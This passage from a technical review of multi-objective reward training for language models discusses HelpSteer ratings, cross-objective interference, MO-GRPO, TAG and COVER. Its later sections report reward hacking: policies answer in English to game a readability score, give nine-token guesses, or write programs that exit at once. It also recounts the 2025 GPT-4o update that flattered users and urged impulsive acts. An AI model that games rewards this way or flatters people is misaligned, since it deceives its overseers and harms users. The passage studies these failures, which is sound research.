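| Verbosity | 1.53 | 3.01 | 0.86 |

The same two groups appear because annotators rated complexity and verbosity low and the other attributes high. This apparent conflict would not affect a policy, since adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues could have removed it by subtracting each attribute's mean before training. The choice of training sets also makes this split more likely, because one of the two informative sets comes from the high-rated group and the other from the low-rated one.

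### What the ratings show without a search

The ratings also contain a more meaningful version of this grouping. Wang and colleagues published each attribute's correlation with helpfulness (1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the same correlations for the successor dataset.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
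|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Rescaling each attribute to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 makes the average squared difference between two attributes with correlation $r$ equal to $2(1-r)$. In HelpSteer, a score that matched helpfulness perfectly would then have an error of 0.30 on correctness and 0.73 on coherence, but 1.49 on verbosity and 1.53 on complexity. The split therefore remains after removing the difference in means, and it can be found in one pass over the ratings, without training a model. Confirming that complexity and verbosity go together would also require their correlation with each other, which is just as easy to compute.

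The correlations also suggest that HelpSteer has fewer than five distinct objectives. Wang and colleagues report that the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing. Separate search runs for helpfulness and correctness would therefore optimise nearly the same objective.

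However, a correlation depends on which responses people rated. HelpSteer2 used stronger models, whose responses were about three times as long. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation between coherence and helpfulness to nearly all of these responses being coherent. Annotators also agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness (0.43 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and such noise tends to lower a correlation. Because a correlation averages over all requests, it can also hide a conflict that arises only on rare, dangerous ones.

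Training on one attribute may also weaken another, even when their ratings are strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer with SteerLM, a method that fine-tunes a language model to produce responses with requested ratings. When they left the helpfulness ratings out of training, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, fell from 7.54 to 7.17. They infer that training for helpfulness alone may make a model less correct, even though the helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.85.

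In the same experiment, leaving out the correctness ratings lowered the TruthfulQA score only to 54.7%, whereas leaving out the verbosity ratings lowered it to 52.2%. If TruthfulQA measured the quality that annotators called correctness, we would expect the correctness ratings to matter most. A difference of 1.4 points on this test is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off.

### Separate outputs still have to become one reward

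The structure of the HelpSteer2 reward model removes the conflict in the two-label example. Wang and colleagues gave a large language model, Llama 3 70B, a final layer with five outputs, one for each attribute, so it can predict verbosity accurately without affecting its coherence prediction.

To train a policy, however, they needed a single number again:

$$\text{reward}=0.65\cdot\text{helpfulness}+0.8\cdot\text{correctness}+0.45\cdot\text{coherence}.$$

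Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. About three-quarters of the total weight is on helpfulness and correctness, which are almost the same thing in this dataset, and complexity and verbosity have no weight. This method is sensible for building an accurate ranker, but it does not show how much correctness anyone would give up for helpfulness.

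Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 but lowered its TruthfulQA score from 60.3% to 56.3%, although correctness had the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format this version of TruthfulQA uses. Comparing the reward model's five outputs on the policy's responses before and after training would help test other explanations. If predicted correctness fell, higher helpfulness or coherence scores made up for it under this weighting. If it rose, the correctness output or the test is a poor proxy, and changing the weights on the five outputs would not reveal the problem.

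SteerLM lets developers postpone choosing the balance between attributes until someone uses the model. In the HelpSteer experiments, requesting more verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. But someone still has to choose which ratings to request. Wang and colleagues requested a 4 on every attribute in those experiments. With HelpSteer2, they got better responses by requesting a 2 on complexity and verbosity.

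### Searching the data for the policy itself

Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the reward models from their search. In a separate experiment, they used the algorithm to choose data for fine-tuning a language model directly. One training set contained HelpSteer responses with an average rating of at least 2.5, and the other contained responses with an average of at most 2. Each of the five validation sets contained the responses rated 3 or higher on one attribute. The objectives were again prediction errors, this time based on how much probability the model gave to the text of the validation responses.

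The table gives hypervolumes for the two smaller models tested, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model. The second column combines the runs for all five preferences.

| Model | Five preferences combined | Best single preference | MOML | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0247 | not reported | 0.0000007 | 0.0000166 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.87 | 3.67 | 0.848 | 0.00085 |

On the larger model, a single run that favoured verbosity had more than four times the hypervolume of MOML. One run does not explore the Pareto front, so much of the advantage must come from better optimisation. Combining the five runs raised the hypervolume by another third.

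The ratios look enormous partly because of the reference point, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of policies trained for different preferences, sets its reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method obtained on each objective. With a reference point like that, a method that scores worst on every objective gets a hypervolume close to zero, even if it is not far behind the others.

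The paper's results are more modest on the ε-metric. This is the factor by which one set of solutions would have to improve to match another on every objective. For the 3-billion-parameter model, MOML would have to improve by a factor of 1.17 and MoCo by 1.24 to match the combined runs. By the same measure, no two of the five runs differed by more than 6% on any attribute, so the preferences mattered little and this search found almost no trade-off.

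That is unsurprising, because the validation sets overlap. A response rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence belongs to all three sets, so learning to predict its text reduces all three errors. The result doesn't rule out a conflict in the model's behaviour. For example, a model can get better at predicting both concise and verbose answers, but it still has to write one or the other when a user asks a question.

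### Other searches over data and weights

*Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also explores the Pareto front of a two-level problem, but it assumes a stricter convexity condition that guarantees a unique best fit at the lower level. Related methods differ in what they search and in whether they can detect a conflict.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses two levels of optimisation to give less weight to unreliable preference labels. The upper level has only one target, agreement with clean preferences. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, suitable weights can recover the result of training on clean labels. The method may correct for noise, but it cannot reveal whether its target is one-sided. If all the clean preferences concerned helpfulness, it would favour data that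 taught helpfulness, with no other objective to measure whether anything else got worse.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) uses several reward models as objectives to score every response in a dataset, and keeps the responses on the first few Pareto fronts. Each later front is the Pareto front of the responses that remain after the earlier fronts are removed. It includes the later fronts because the first contains too few responses. For each preference, it then trains a policy on the responses whose scores lie closest to that preference. The search does not change the reward models.

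*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights on several rewards while the policy trains. It used models from three families and problems in mathematics and coding. In some tests, the best versions of the policy could not be told apart on clarity, so choosing between them meant trading accuracy against response length. The search compared versions of the policy rather than a reward model's errors in predicting ratings.

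## Does training on a combined reward prevent one-sided results?

Training a policy on a combined reward can still produce one-sided results, even though the reward counts every objective, because training only raises the total, which can rise while the reward for one objective falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this pattern cross-objective interference. They derive a formula for when a small training step will cause it, and compare nine ways of combining rewards to see how often it happens.

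### What one small step does to each objective

Suppose a policy gives response $y$ to a prompt with probability $p(y)$, and the combined reward gives that response a score of $s(y)$. Lu and Jiang consider an idealised training step that raises the average score while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it was. The step multiplies each probability by an exponential of the score and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a small step size $\eta$, this gives

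$$p^+(y)\approx p(y)\big(1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. Responses that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by the reward for objective $m$ and summing over responses gives the change in that objective's average:

$$\Delta r_m\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

The covariance is taken over the responses the policy currently writes for one prompt, then averaged over prompts. The score on an objective rises if responses with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that objective, and falls if they tend to do worse.

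Take two rewards with equal weights, standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance with each other is −0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.025. Each reward's covariance with the weighted sum is half its own variance plus half of that number:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,s)=0.5(0.01)+0.5(-0.025)=-0.0075,$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,s)=0.5(0.25)+0.5(-0.025)=+0.1125.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the first reward falls by about 0.0008, the second rises by 0.011, and the combined score rises by 0.005. A developer who watches only the combined score would see an improvement and miss the fall in the first reward. The second reward has more influence despite the equal weights because it varies five times as much as the first. The first reward would rise only if its weight were above 0.71.

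If the developer first divides each reward by its standard deviation, both covariances become 0.5(1) + 0.5(−0.5) = +0.25, and both rewards rise. The same is true of any two equally weighted rewards unless their correlation is −1, but with three rewards, one can still fall. For example, if a reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two others, its covariance with the equally weighted sum is (1 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.07.

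The covariances also change as the policy changes, so an objective that improves early in training can fall later. The covariances shrink towards zero when the policy's responses stop varying. A covariance near zero may therefore mean either that the policy consistently does well on an objective or that it no longer writes any response that does.

### Rewards on different scales

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already found that variance matters in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. When there are several rewards, ordinary GRPO adds them up before calculating the advantage $A$. Ichihara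 and colleagues prove that, for very large groups,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. In the example above, the correlations are −0.33 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second, so the second almost completely determines which responses training favours. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding, which gives a correlation of 0.5 for both.

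Researchers tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's translations from before and after training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama 3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
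| Sarashina 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina 3B | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen 3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy on all three models. In one example, Llama avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. Oddly, MO-GRPO hardly changed either reward on Qwen but won 88.8% of the comparisons, so the judge must have responded to something that neither average captures.

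The same loophole appeared in translation into Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, while training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0% respectively. Most of MO-GRPO's advantage here came from not exploiting a flaw in the reward that was easy to fix.

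Their other two experiments are less informative about trade-offs. In one, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards with very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned slowly, but the options had the same average ranking under all three rewards, so the problem was noise, not conflict. In the other, one reward came from a general reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the second was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first and lowered the second, whereas MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider that the best outcome when the rewards conflict, but it also means that training achieved very little.

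### Nine ways of combining the same rewards

A better rule for combining rewards might prevent interference. Lu and Jiang compared nine methods. Five work on the rewards themselves, including the weighted sum, a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation, and a Lagrangian method that increases an objective's weight when that objective falls below a minimum. The other four combine gradients, the directions in which each objective would push the network's parameters.

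The main experiment used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a fifth held out for testing. Each response received three rewards, each 0 or 1. Accuracy required the correct final answer, and clarity required visible steps and a marked answer. Conciseness required a response shorter than the average so far in training, so the limit fell as responses got shorter.

Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improved. They ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. The other two were the weighted sum, which showed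 interference, and PAMA, which failed to learn. The pattern with GRPO was similar, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

Accuracy can fall from its peak and still finish above its starting point. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy under the weighted sum rose from 0.02 to about 0.50, then fell to 0.36. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version started at 0.48 and finished between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA.

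Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

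The combined reward prevented the worst one-sided result, a policy that writes two tokens and never solves a problem. But it also left accuracy a third lower than the model could have reached. Accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak under the combined reward and by only 0.059 when accuracy was the sole objective, so instability accounts for less than half of the decline. Some users might accept this loss in exchange for shorter answers, but a team that trained only on the combined reward would not know how much accuracy it had lost.

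The pattern extends to larger models and other tasks. Among models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5 and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3. When the small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model was trained to write programs, the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summaries fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

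A common check for conflicting objectives would not have detected this. The check is whether the objectives' gradients point in opposing directions. On the three small models, they mostly pointed in slightly similar or unrelated directions throughout training.

The covariance formula was also an unreliable warning that an objective would decline. It worked on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where Lu and Jiang used a word count as the helpfulness reward. Helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. On the mathematics and summary tasks, the covariances of accuracy and coverage were almost never negative, but both objectives still fell.

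Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the formula being local, meaning it describes a single step. That explanation is incomplete, because an objective that rises at every small step should also rise over all the steps together. Real training steps must have differed from the idealised one. One possible reason is that a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one response can change many others. Averaging the covariance over a whole run may also hide a shorter period when it was negative.

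### Why the same training affects models differently

To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang ask when training can get stuck. Let $V$ be the policy's average combined score and $V^*$ the best it could achieve. They look for conditions under which

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ge\mu\,(V^*-V),\qquad \mu>0.$$

The left side measures the slope of the score. Under this inequality, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the slope can be zero only where the score is the best possible, so training cannot stall at a poor policy. A larger $\mu$ means a steeper slope and faster progress.

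In the formula, $\mu$ is larger when the policy gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high combined score, and when the gradients from its tokens reinforce each other. A model that rarely writes solutions that are correct, clear and short might therefore end up writing ones that are clear and short but incorrect.

This account is plausible, but Lu and Jiang did not test it by measuring $\mu$ on the Qwen models, because some of its terms require too much computation for a modern language model. They describe it mainly as an explanatory framework. The formula may also be uninformative for long responses. If a policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and with a value that small, the formula may well not give a positive $\mu$ for any of the models. Even a large $\mu$ would guarantee progress only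 on the combined score, which can rise while one objective falls.

### An easy reward can crowd out a hard one

The choice of rewards matters as well as the choice of model. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens when a developer adds an easy reward, such as brevity, to a hard one, such as correctness.

Li and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with three actions, one of which earns nothing. Suppose the other two are a quick guess, which is always brief and is correct 10% of the time, and careful reasoning, which is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. Adding the rewards for correctness and brevity gives the guess an average of 1.10 and the reasoning 1.01. They prove that GRPO, averaged over its random sampling, then converges to guessing from any starting point, even if the policy initially prefers to reason, in which case correctness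 falls from 91% to 10%.

Each reward is sound on its own, but their sum gives a brief wrong answer the same score as a long correct one, and the brief answer earns its point more reliably. The obvious remedy is to give brevity less weight. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the sum strongly favours reasoning, which scores 0.83 against 0.19 for guessing.

However, GRPO can undo this correction on hard problems, because the small weight on brevity has no effect when every response in the group is wrong. If eight responses are all wrong and only one is brief, the brief one gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the brief response has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the reward for brevity were 0.5.

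Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems and defined brevity as fewer than 200 tokens. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. The last row uses their own method, TAG, which rewards brevity only in correct answers.

| Training reward | Solved, 1.7B | Tokens, 1.7B | Solved, 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
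| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 9 | 21.7% | 9 |
| TAG | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

A nine-token response is an answer with no working. Equal weights left the larger model better than it was before training, but it solved only about a third as many problems as it did when trained on correctness alone. A team that had not done the correctness-only run could see the improvement as success.

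MO-GRPO also failed, although it had prevented one-sided training in translation. It corrects differences in scale, but the correctness and brevity rewards were both already 0 or 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness reward does not vary, so only brevity affects the update. Ichihara and colleagues warn that giving objectives equal influence is unsuitable when one matters more than another.

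Rewarding the lower of the two scores applies Chebyshev scalarisation to each response, with equal weights. This reward gives no credit for a brief wrong answer, so it should have avoided this failure. But at the end of training on the smaller model, only 12.5% of responses were both brief and correct, compared with 16.4% under TAG. TAG's policy would therefore have scored higher on this reward than the policy trained on it. The reward may have been reasonable, but training got stuck on guesses that were occasionally right.

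Li and colleagues also simulated a flawed grader that gave credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. With equal weights, nearly every answer became negative, and the two models solved 2.6% and 4.1% of the problems. With a weight of 0.1 on the flawed reward and 0.9 on the other, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6%, but the smaller model solved only 4.0%. Every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the flawed reward led to the same collapse in the smaller model, and lower weights only delayed it.

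The results were similar for programming. When the extra reward was for running quickly, weighting the two rewards equally reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% under correctness-only training to 9.6% on the smaller model, and from 59.3% to 35.0% on the larger one. Many of the programs were fast but wrong. When the speed threshold was so strict that no correct program could meet it, the policies learned to write programs that exited immediately.

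These results make it harder to attribute differences in interference to the model alone. Lu and Jiang found that most methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whereas Li and colleagues found severe collapse on Qwen3-1.7B. The two studies used different problems and different versions of the model. Lu and Jiang's clarity reward also required visible steps, so a bare answer could not earn it. Neither study isolated the effect of this requirement.

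### Changing the weights during training

If fixed weights fail because some objectives are easier than others, a developer could adjust the weights as training goes on. Lu and Jiang built a controller, COVER, that does this with covariances. At each step it estimates how strongly each objective's reward varies with the update that training is about to make. If a running average of this covariance, $\bar c_m$, falls below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the weight $\lambda_m$:

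$$\log\lambda_m\leftarrow\log\lambda_m+\eta_\lambda\max(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m).$$

Here $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast the weight rises. COVER never lowers a weight directly, although an objective's share of the total weight falls when other weights rise. If every covariance stays above its target, training proceeds as with an ordinary weighted sum. The target can be positive, so COVER can respond before an objective starts to fall.

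On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target for accuracy reduced the fall from its peak from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Lower targets helped less:

| Target for accuracy | Final weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
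| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached a target of 0.20 or more, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. In the runs that worked, COVER therefore acted more like a schedule that steadily shifts weight to accuracy than a controller that responds to danger. The improvement came with longer responses and lower conciseness. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at another's expense and does not produce a Pareto improvement.

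To test whether fixed weights would do as well, Lu and Jiang compared COVER on IFEval with a run that used COVER's average weights throughout training. COVER scored higher on following constraints (0.714 against 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). The timing of the weight changes seems to matter, but neither run was better on every objective.

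COVER's results elsewhere were mixed. It reduced the fall in working programs from 0.141 to 0.090, again with a loss of conciseness, but it did not stop the summaries from collapsing. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only a low target of 0.10 reliably helped. When GRPO replaced the main training algorithm, COVER did about as well as equal weights on all three small models, including the two that suffered interference.

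*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two other methods. The first measures how much hypervolume the latest version of the policy adds to the versions already found, then multiplies the next batch of rewards by a number that grows with this contribution. The multiplier is the same for every response, so it does not change the balance between objectives. Under GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet in the GRPO experiments on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy differed from the fixed-weight runs by up to 0.018 and response length by up to 82 tokens. These differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

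The second method does change the balance. For each objective it computes

$$I_i=\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\ \sum_k\nabla J_k\Big\rangle,$$

where $J_i$ is the average reward for objective $i$. This number is large if the objective's gradient is large and points in a direction that also helps the others. Each weight is multiplied by an exponential of $I_i$, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness, which the model learned quickly, fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

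With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the gradient method gave an average accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. Three sets of fixed weights reached similar accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. But the comparison depends heavily on the training settings. In the experiments for the hypervolume method, which used a constant learning rate, fixed weights that favoured conciseness and clarity reached an accuracy of 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. In later tests that used the same learning rate for all methods, the gradient method still gave the best results overall.

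The gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. Lu and Jiang included the gradient method among their nine methods. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal weights. So dynamic weights can speed up training when a model can improve on every objective, but there is little evidence that they prevent interference when it cannot.

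### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing weights by paying the easy reward only when the hard one is satisfied. Their method, trust-anchored gating (TAG), calls the hard reward the anchor, $R_P$, and combines it with the easy reward $R_A$ as

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a correct and brief response earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and any wrong one earns 0. A group with only wrong answers therefore doesn't train the policy to be brief. Unlike the rule that takes the lower score, TAG still rewards long correct answers, so the policy can learn to solve a problem before it learns to be brief. Li and colleagues prove that in their simplified model this leads to careful reasoning from any starting point.

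In the mathematics experiments, TAG produced responses that were 33% shorter on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one than those from correctness-only training, but its solve rate was 3 to 5 percentage points lower. It also avoided the collapse into negative answers. On the programming tasks, TAG solved about as many problems as correctness-only training, and its programs ran faster where speed was compatible with correctness.

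TAG requires one reward to serve as the anchor. A developer can choose it, but Li and colleagues also offer an automatic test. They train a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward whose policy has moved least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that a policy that finds a shortcut, such as answering every problem with the same number, moves far from normal behaviour. On the Qwen models, policies trained on the easy rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the test always selected correctness.

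The test could fail if nearly every response already earns one of the rewards, because that reward would barely move the policy and the test would then select it as the anchor. Li and colleagues caution that small movement does not guarantee agreement with what the developer wants. They also leave open what to do when several objectives deserve priority, as helpfulness and harmlessness arguably do.

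### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One-sided results have also reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

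OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of its training signals. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in a GPT-4o update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model gave supportive but insincere answers. OpenAI added that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

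Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* that a few expert testers had found the model "slightly off" before its release and that OpenAI released it anyway. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any other safety risk.

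OpenAI observed the change in behaviour but inferred its cause. To confirm that user ratings were responsible, it would have to train the same update with and without them and compare the two models for sycophancy. User ratings are a plausible cause because a thumbs up can mean that an answer was right or merely that it was pleasant to read. Agreeing with the user may be an easier way to earn one than solving a difficult problem, much as being brief was easier than being correct for Li and colleagues' models.

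## Is a measured trade-off a real conflict between the objectives?

A trade-off between two scores is a real conflict only if, in people's judgement, no possible response or reachable policy dominates the ones on the front. A measured front cannot establish this alone, because it covers only the policies a team happened to train, scored on a limited set of prompts by proxies (measurable stand-ins for a quality, such as a classifier's score or a word count). Changing the policies, prompts or proxies can move the front.

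### Fronts that moved when the training changed

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved a front by rewriting the training prompts. They argue that a purely harmful request gives a model no way to be both safe and helpful, so training on such requests mostly teaches it to refuse. Their method, MORA, merges each harmful request with an unrelated innocent one. One merged prompt combines a request for ways to get a legally parked car towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy. The best response is to decline the first part and answer the second.

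A language model writes four merged versions of each pair of requests, and the policy answers each version eight times. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the answers safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores their quality. Huang and colleagues discard any version whose answers are all safe or all unsafe, then keep the one with the widest quality gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one. Those two answers become the chosen and rejected responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Huang and colleagues replace the ordinary safety data with the resulting 5,856 examples.

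In the table, harmlessness is the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Helpfulness is a win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, judged by a language model. RSDPO-W, an earlier method, trains on the pair of sampled responses with the largest gap in reward.

| Training of the Llama 3 policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
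| DPO, harmlessness data only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| DPO, both kinds mixed | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| RSDPO-W, both kinds mixed | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| MORA, both kinds mixed | 96.5 | 79.1 |
| MORA, harmlessness first, then helpfulness | 99.3 | 73.2 |
| MORA, helpfulness first, then harmlessness | 99.8 | 64.4 |

With mixed data, MORA dominates all three ordinary DPO policies, including the helpfulness specialist. A team that had only those three policies would have concluded that high harmlessness requires giving up about 40 points of helpfulness. When Huang and colleagues trained on one objective after the other, the specialist stayed ahead on helpfulness by 4 or 13 points, depending on the order. The order of training doesn't change what people want, so a gap that depends on it comes from the procedure.

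As with XSTest, the two tests use different prompts and a policy could score 100% on both, so the original trade-off was not a conflict between possible responses. Harmlessness training had made the policy worse at answering innocent requests. Neither test includes innocent requests that sound dangerous, so a policy could wrongly refuse those without lowering its score on either test.

Huang and colleagues have weaker support for their explanation that the prompts themselves limit the achievable scores. They sampled 16, 32 and then 64 responses per prompt and found that the share of responses with each helpfulness score hardly changed. But drawing more responses from the same policy should leave that share about the same, even as it raises the best score in the set. In another experiment, they added up to 5,000 merged examples to a fixed set of safety data. Helpfulness rose to 73% while harmlessness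 stayed above 97%. To show that merging caused the gain, they would also need to add 5,000 unmerged examples that had passed the same filters.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, kept the data and changed the training step instead. Their method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss. Ordinary weighted training follows $g_0$, the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. RACO follows

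$$G=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|},\qquad 0\le c<1,$$

where $\tilde G$ is a mixture of the gradients that favours whichever objective the step would otherwise help least. No objective's coefficient in this mixture may exceed the weight that the user gave it, which stops the correction from overriding the user's priorities.

Suppose the gradients of two losses are $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is then $g_0=(0.7,0.2)$. For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the step direction. These products are 0.70 and −0.15, so the first loss falls and the second rises. With $c=0.4$, the correction puts all its weight on $g_2$, and the direction becomes about (0.57, 0.46). The products are now 0.57 and 0.18, so both losses fall. A trade-off under the plain weighted step may therefore disappear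 under another step from the same policy.

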